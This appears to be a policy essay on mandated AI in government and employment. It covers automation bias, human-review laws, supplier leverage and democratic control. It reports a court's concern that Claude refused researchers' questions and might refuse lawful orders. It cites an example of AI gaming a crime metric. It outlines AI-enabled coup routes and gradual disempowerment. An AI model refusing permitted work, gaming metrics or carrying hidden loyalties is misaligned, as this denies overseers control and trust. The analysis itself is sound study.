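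The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the families' account, but the company could have changed other things at the same time.

No court has yet ruled on whether staff had to follow the algorithm or whether the families can represent other patients in a class action. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until September 14 to submit expert evidence on the class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about the premiums patients had paid (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

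### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Even people who face no penalty for overriding a machine often miss its mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems but occasionally failed to. They responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

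AI can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing ratings that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
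| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group got fewer than half of these scans right. The study had no group working without AI, so harder scans could explain part of the drop.

Explaining an AI's output may not help people catch its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and X-rays. Clinicians got 73% right on their own. An accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Adding an image that highlighted what the biased model had relied on recovered only 2 of those 11 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

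Language models may be harder to check because their errors are as fluent as their correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people confuse this fluency with reliability. They also say that one cause of overreliance is organisations treating AI as authoritative. An employer that makes a tool compulsory gives its staff the impression that the tool is authoritative.

In 2025 Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. One group received sound advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group with sound advice scored 85% and the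 group with errors scored 73%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.

However, people don't always defer to machines more than to each other. In three experiments on public decisions, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. More than 1,300 of them were Dutch civil servants, who may have been unusually wary because they took part after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. In one of the other experiments, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it concerned someone from an ethnic minority, so the problem may be that people follow advice selectively.

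These experiments show how little protection a reviewer offers when the system fails. Researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make, so the results aren't evidence that AI made decisions worse overall. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch a third of its mistakes, about 13 wrong decisions per 1,000 still get through.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

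Many governments have built their rules for algorithms on human review. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concludes that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

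Green thinks this does more harm than leaving a gap in the rules, because a promise of human review can lead people to accept a bad system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it. The court doubted the program's accuracy, and he argues that it should have examined the program more closely instead of trusting judges to correct for its faults.

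Reviewers also make convenient scapegoats. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief, who had chosen to use the software, blamed a "horrible investigation" and disciplined two officers, though he admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Researchers call a person who takes the blame for a system's failure a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Officials can punish reviewers for overriding the system in normal times and for following it after a scandal.

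Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If it wants people to review the algorithm's outputs, it would also have to test whether they can, starting with ordinary volunteers in a laboratory and then its own staff. In the second, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

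He would not put a person in every decision. If a decision needs little discretion and a trustworthy algorithm exists, he would let the algorithm do most of it. He would leave a decision to people alone if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and an agency should use an algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

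This plan is better than assuming that any reviewer will do, but its timing matters. An elected body can easily reject a system before an agency buys it. Five years later, when the staff who could work without the system have left, rejecting it might stop benefit payments. The first report should therefore include an exit plan. The proposal also assumes that an agency is free to conclude that an algorithm is unsuitable, but it isn't free to do so if a statute already requires it to use one. In that case, the legislature would need to see the tests before passing the law.

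### What the law guarantees

The best-known laws that require a person differ in whom they bind and in how much the person must do.

| Law | Basic guarantee | Is a nominal reviewer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A trained person with authority can oversee a high-risk system | No, but one who always agrees might be |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by a machine alone, with exceptions | No, according to regulators and courts |
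| California's SB 947 | No firing or discipline by a machine alone | A signature is not, but a shallow check might be |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, benefits and credit. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the article's stated aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

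Neither article requires a person to check every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An office would break Article 26 if it appointed an untrained clerk with no power to override the AI. If it appointed a trained clerk and gave her 37 minutes a file, it could probably claim to comply, unless courts read "support" to include enough time. The Act does not prohibit the office from penalising her for overriding the AI.

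These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July delayed them until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to face decisions that a machine makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

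A law may also authorise fully automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Under this exception, the same statute that orders an office to use an AI system could also let the system decide alone.

A literal reading of Article 22 would let an employer avoid it by having somebody approve each output, and Green warns that the article may encourage this. European regulators reject that reading. Their guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have mostly taken the same view. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that human involvement in deactivating several drivers' accounts was much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly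 on it. Having a bank employee sign the refusal letter therefore does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

A claimant still has to find out how little the reviewer did, which usually takes a lawsuit. Article 22 also does not protect her if the reviewer really considers the case and then defers to the system.

Lawmakers have been loosening these rules. Since February 2026 Britain has allowed most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Its new law does clarify that a decision counts as automated if no person had *meaningful* involvement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment and appears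 not to have become law.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) described it as the first such law in the United States. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the decision, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If the human cannot corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must also receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her.

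A manager who merely signs the dismissal would not satisfy the law, because she has corroborated nothing. But the law sets no standard for her training, her independence or the time she spends, and it lets her use the same data that produced the output. Suppose software gives a warehouse worker a low productivity score because her scanner was broken. A manager who checks the score against the scanner's records will find that they agree. She would discover the fault only if she talked to the worker or looked at the shelves, which the law allows but does not require. An earlier version of the law required an independent investigation, according to the California Legislature.

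Employers may also argue that they did not "primarily" rely on the software. The law does not define the word, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over it. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

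The Act also bars employers from using an automated system to infer an employee's protected status, to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights, or to break employment, safety or civil rights laws. But its rules on human review and notice cover only discipline and dismissal. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have applied to hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The Act doesn't give anyone a right to work without AI, so an employer could dismiss someone for refusing to use it, as long as a person made the decision.

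California also enacted AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. A legislature with such a law could not easily adopt Lobel's ban on human intervention.

### A right to stay offline

In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved an amendment to the cantonal constitution that creates a right to "digital integrity". The right includes protection against abusive processing of personal data, security online, and a right to an offline life. In November 2024, about 92% of voters in the canton of Neuchâtel approved a similar right.

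An offline right lets a person deal with the state on paper, by phone or at a counter, but it doesn't guarantee that a human makes the decision. A clerk in Geneva could accept a handwritten form, type it into an AI system and mail the system's decision to the claimant. Conversely, someone may be entitled to human intervention under the GDPR but able to request it only through an online form.

The wording is also very general, so courts will have to decide how much it requires of each office. France's highest administrative court was more specific in a 2022 case about residence permits. It held that the government could make people apply online, but had to help those who struggled and offer another route to anyone who still could not apply. The ruling does not help people who can apply online but prefer paper.

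Offline services also preserve part of an office's fallback capacity. If 5% of claimants apply on paper, the office must keep forms, counters and some staff who know how to use them. But those staff stay in practice at deciding claims only if they decide the paper claims themselves.

### When human review makes decisions worse

Involving a person doesn't always help, though all of these laws are based on the assumption that it does. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did somewhat worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI outperformed people.

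*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found the same problem outside the laboratory, in American bail decisions. It compared judges' overrides of a risk score with what would have happened if they had followed the score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, which suggests that an agency should look at each reviewer's record before deciding how much discretion to allow.

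Goh, Gallo and colleagues found a similar example with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had already selected and written up the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

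In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that human officials often fail to provide the accuracy, individual attention and reasons that people might want from a human decision-maker. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, made by a system with accuracy, fair procedure, privacy and equality built in. This would give a benefits claimant grounds to challenge a badly built system, while a right to a human decision might only get her a second review by a tired official.

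Calibration has a narrower meaning in statistics. A system is calibrated if about 30% of the claims it rates as 30% likely to be invalid turn out to be invalid, and likewise for other ratings. A calibrated system can still be useless. If 10% of all claims are invalid, a program that gave every claim a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell one claim from another. Huq's standard is much more demanding, but a claimant would find it hard to enforce. Although she can see that no human read her file, she can't tell whether a system is accurate for people like her unless somebody has tested it and published the results.

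Human review works better when the reviewer has information the system doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, an undetected technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike a clerk who has only an AI summary, they had heard the caller and could search the family's records.

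The evidence therefore supports Huq where the outcome is measurable, the system has proved more accurate, and the reviewer has only the information the system has. A human reviewer is the better choice when she has other information or when the decision depends on value judgements that error rates can't settle, such as how much hardship should excuse a late claim. Nearly all the experiments involve people who could override the system freely, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers with backlogs and targets would do.

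People who are poor at correcting individual decisions could still tell whether a system has started to fail by using the random samples that Engstrom and Ho propose. Suppose a benefits system normally gets 2% of claims wrong, and officials check 100 claims each month. They would find six or more errors in less than 2% of months. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10%, they would find at least six in about 94% of months. This assumes that the officials decide their 100 claims correctly and without seeing the system's answer, so the office would still need some people who can do the work without AI.

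## Who gains control when AI is required

When a statute or an employer makes AI compulsory, a clerk can no longer refuse to use it. Someone else, such as her manager, a minister or the company that supplies the system, may gain control as a result, but possibly nobody will.

Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who has it and at what level. A minister may control the rules for housing benefit but have no say over the AI model that applies them. She can also lose control without her supplier gaining it, just as people can lose control without an AI gaining it. Suppose the supplier updates its model, and the new version applies the rules more strictly to self-employed claimants. The minister's policy has changed without her consent, but the supplier doesn't control benefits policy either, because it never intended the change and may not know about it.

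### What each party gains and loses

| Party | What it may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Power to change, restrict or withdraw a system that others need | Freedom from a state that now cares how it behaves |
| Employer | Closer monitoring, and less need for any one worker | A cheap way to leave its supplier |
| Head of government | Power to change thousands of decisions with one instruction | Warnings from officials, and any use the supplier forbids |
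| Legislature | One rule that applies the same way everywhere | Knowledge of how the rule works in practice |
| Court | Power to correct every similar decision with one ruling | Reasons it can question, and freedom to stop the system |
| Official | Time to decide more cases | Power to refuse, delay or soften a decision |
| Worker | Higher output, and sometimes a stronger bargaining position | Power to refuse the tool |
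| Citizen | A way to compare her case with others, if the records are open | A clerk who could make an exception for her |

Employers can gain control over workers while losing it to suppliers. The law can make workers much weaker or much stronger, depending on whether a person must approve each decision. In the earlier example, an office cut its caseworkers from 100 to 30 and still decided 1,000 cases a day. If the law lets the system decide alone, a strike by all 30 might not delay any cases. If a person must approve each decision, each striker holds up about 33 cases a day, compared with 10 before the cuts.

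Citizens usually have the fewest options. A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital could once explain this to a clerk, who might excuse the delay. If the clerk must follow the AI system, nobody the claimant can reach has the power to help her.

### What suppliers can do

A supplier can change how an office decides its cases without the office's agreement. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it had scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 to stop working in its customers' software on December 11, 2026, along with versions that customers had adapted to their own work, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from December 1, which would keep customers' software working but change its answers and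 costs. An office would notice a shutdown, but after a redirect it might start refusing different families without noticing.

Suppliers can also raise prices. The replacement that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token. If our office sends the model 30,000 tokens for each claim and gets 2,000 back, switching raises its bill for 250,000 claims a year from about $2,900 to $10,000. A real system would cost far more than its tokens, but the seventy caseworkers the office let go would cost $4.2 million a year at $60,000 each. A sole supplier could raise the price 400-fold before people became cheaper, and even then the office would need a year to train them.

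For now, competition prevents suppliers from raising the price of a model that an office relies on. OpenAI itself sells another new model for less than it charged for GPT-5 mini. Changing or withdrawing a model gives a supplier more leverage than raising its price, because the office has to test any replacement before using it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers use AI models from several companies. On August 14, 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would give it no new models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because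 Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but wrote that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for its own models in Cursor. Programmers could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and connected it to Cursor themselves.

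OpenAI never carried out its plan. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. The editor, now called Grok Build, gets the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's flagship model, Astra. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections governing how customers use its models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

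It is unclear whether OpenAI or SpaceX conceded more. OpenAI got new terms after threatening to leave, and SpaceX got models that OpenAI had said it would withhold. Cursor was able to negotiate because only about 5% of its traffic ran on OpenAI's models. If that share had been 95%, Cursor would have had eleven weeks to rebuild its product or accept whatever OpenAI asked for. But the 5% is an average. A programmer who used only OpenAI's models in Cursor stood to lose access to all of them there, though she had no part in the dispute.

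### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the appeals court's opinion.

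Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

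Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in August that one of the two designations violated the First Amendment, and her permanent injunction still blocks it and related actions by other agencies. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

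The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Department of War could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. But the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had found.

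Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, so this ruling may not be the last. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

So far the state has had more control than Anthropic over the state's own purchases, but it couldn't make Anthropic change its terms. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Losing the department as a customer therefore did not threaten its survival.

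The department also needed time to stop using Anthropic's models. It used them to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By November 20 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it no longer used Claude for "war activities". The department had other suppliers, since by July 2025 it had also signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each side lost something it valued, and neither gained much control over the other.

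Thayer (2026) argues the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects when a supplier of critical systems reserves control over lawful military uses. His objection has some democratic force because voters elected the government, not Anthropic. But if the department can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic's terms only limit what Anthropic sells. They become a veto over policy only if no other supplier can meet the department's needs, which is another reason for a state to avoid depending on a single supplier.

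Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The designation power could now reach other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. For example, a company that sells software for benefits decisions might forbid its customers to cut off a family's benefits without human review. The ruling concerned national security and may never affect such a company, but it would have to consider that possibility before refusing a government's request.

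The dispute also shows how dependence can weaken courts. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains "vital AI technology" during a war (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Similarly, a judge asked to suspend a benefits system run by AI would have to weigh the harm to families whose payments would stop.

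### Officials who can refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and a new prosecutor took over within two weeks.

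Replacing officials with AI makes this kind of resistance less likely. Suppose each official who learns of an unlawful order has a 2% chance of leaking it, whatever the others do. With 100 officials, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

If each official independently had a 2% chance of exposing a secret order, the chance that at least one would expose it is 45% with thirty officials and 6% with three. Real officials influence each other, since they may fear the same minister or take courage from a colleague. But an order that only three people see is still easier to keep secret than one that a hundred must carry out.

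The power to refuse does not always protect the public. Australian officials kept Robodebt running despite a ruling against its method, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old bail practices after an elected legislature tried to change them.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to the seizure of a whole state. A person who wants to take power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and coups have failed because they refused. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of those people, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

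One person or a small group could gain control in several ways. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve her, and every ministry that used the model would then be using a system with that hidden loyalty. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons faster than anyone could respond. These scenarios involve systems that outperform human experts at such tasks.

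Compulsory AI matters most to the first route, because a mandate could make replacing officials with AI routine and lawful long before anyone misused the technology. The danger also depends on which officials are replaced. An AI system that handles housing benefits could not be used to arrest a judge, but a leader could use it to punish a hostile city by delaying payments there.

Courts, rival agencies and audit logs could all help prevent a coup. A court can rule an order unlawful, but police systems that obey only the head of government would not enforce the ruling. Rival agencies can resist if their systems come from different suppliers and are controlled by different people, so requiring the whole government to use one system would weaken that protection. Logs can show who gave each instruction if someone outside the chain of command keeps them. That person would also need to read them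 quickly, because an annual audit would come too late to stop a coup that takes one night.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. Such a system could be a better safeguard than an official, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family, and every copy would refuse. But a leader who managed to retrain it would have the help of all its copies.

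The Anthropic ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a model partly because it fears the model will refuse orders. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department was worried about refusals of lawful orders. But no supplier can prove in advance that its model will refuse only unlawful orders, so governments may prefer to buy models that refuse nothing.

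These objections show that the outcome depends on who designs and inspects the systems, but they don't refute the central point that a leader who needs fewer people has fewer people who could refuse. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such a coup is, and armed forces still need very large numbers of people today.

### From an election to a decision

Democratic control can also fail without anyone plotting against it. A legislature controls a compulsory AI system only if it can find out what the system does, change its rules, pay for an alternative and hold someone responsible for failures. This fits Chin and colleagues' account, in which a controller must be able to set new goals, observe results and act on them. The controller also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates who share its goals. A legislature without an alternative lacks that capacity, because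 it has no good option when a supplier declines to make a change.

Suppose a party wins an election after promising that people who take temporary work will keep their housing benefit. The promise has to pass through several stages before it affects a family.

| Stage | What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters choose the policy | The promise never defines temporary work |
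| Statute | The legislature exempts pay from jobs shorter than six months | The department claims the system cannot apply the rule, and legislators have no expert to check |
| Instructions | Officials translate the statute for the system | Someone copies an old three-month definition |
| Software | The supplier makes the change and tests it | The supplier refuses, or demands a price the department cannot pay |
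| Decision | Families get the right amount | A clerk notices an error but cannot override it |
| Appeal and reporting | Errors reach the legislature | Few families appeal, and the department reports only average accuracy |

The three-month mistake would be easy to make and hard to notice. Suppose the department decides 500,000 claims a year, and the system gets all 15,000 claims involving jobs of between three and six months wrong, or 3% of the total. If it already got 2% wrong, its error rate would rise to about 5%. Officials who check 100 random claims a month, as in the previous section, would find six or more errors in only about 38% of months.

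If 40,000 claims involve temporary work of any kind, a separate check of 100 of them would find more than a third wrong. Legislators therefore need the power to order tests of the rule they changed. They also need one named person who certifies that the system follows the statute and can stop it if it doesn't. Without that person, the minister can blame the official, the official can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the official's instructions.

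### When software is easier to control than clerks

Clerks might apply the new rule no better. Some would forget it, others would misread it, and a few might dislike it and quietly ignore it. Their mistakes would be scattered through thousands of files, and nobody could find them without rereading the files. If the system records the length of each job, the department can find all 15,000 families with one search, correct the definition and pay them what it owes, and a court could order it to do so.

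Software that applies rules uniformly could give an elected legislature more control over its officials than it has ever had, but it could also give a minister more power to break the law. The outcome depends largely on who may change the software's instructions. A minister who can change them privately gains the control that clerks used to have. If the department must publish every change and the legislature can reject it, voters and courts may see more of the actual policy than they could when it depended on clerks' habits.

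Publishing the instructions is less useful when the system is a learned model, because its behaviour also depends on its training. Legislators would also need the test results and people who can interpret them. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that parliaments already struggle to keep up with technologies that advance faster than the law.

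Publicly owned or open-weight models would take some control away from suppliers, because a government that runs its own copy decides when to update it. But then no company could refuse to supply a government that misused the model, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Few people would choose a private company as their main protection against their own government, so a state that adopts a public model needs courts, legislators or independent agencies with the power to stop such misuse.

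## From dependence to a lasting loss of human control: the argument and its objections

A court or legislature can stop a government from misusing an AI system only if the country can manage without that system for a while. Some researchers fear that dependence could spread through so many institutions that people would lose control of all of them and never get it back. This is the hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*. With required use included, the argument for it has five premises and a conclusion:

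1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most of the tasks through which people run institutions.
2. Competition and rules make its use compulsory.
3. Fallback capacity disappears.
4. Institutions that no longer need people's work or consent serve them less.
5. People cannot coordinate to reverse this.
6. Humanity therefore loses effective control for good.

Only the second premise is about required use. An office that adopts AI voluntarily can still lose its trained staff, and an employer who replaces her workers with AI no longer needs them, whether or not she had to replace them. But if AI stayed optional, some people and organisations would keep working without it, and others could learn from them how to return to the old methods. Requiring AI strengthens the argument mainly because it removes these holdouts.

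The conclusion needs all five premises, so someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about 33%. At 50% each, the conclusion would get about 3%. People could also lose control in other ways, such as a coup, so these figures are not estimates of the total risk.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution *aligned* to the extent that it satisfies what people want. They think economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so their leaders have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason easy to overlook, because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

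People earn money by working and decide what firms produce by spending it. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, that income would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted.

People could lose influence even as they got richer. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while household spending grows from 70 to 140, households can buy twice as much, but their choices direct 14% of the economy instead of 70%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. They call it *absolute* disempowerment when AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

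States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their subjects. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Their main example of the opposite is the *rentier state*, which gets its income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore its citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might be in a similar position.

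Culture depends on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whatever happened to its human followers. Refusing AI could also cut people off from culture. If most public discussion passed through AI systems, people might in practice need one to take part, much as they now need lawyers to deal with courts.

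Losses in one of these areas can spread to the others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising to influence laws and attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to repair a loss in one area can also cause a loss in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but those living on the payments would have no taxes to threaten to withhold. They would lose that leverage over the state, and the state would gain leverage over them because they depended on its payments.

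All of this could happen even if no AI system sought power, every system did what its owner asked, and every firm, ministry and user had a sensible reason for each step. Kulveit and colleagues support the argument mostly with historical analogies and do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He worried that machine learning would make people much better at achieving what they can measure than at achieving what they want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes, and the system might do this partly by discouraging people from reporting them. Each institution would look successful by its own figures, and people would gradually lose the ability to tell that it was failing them.

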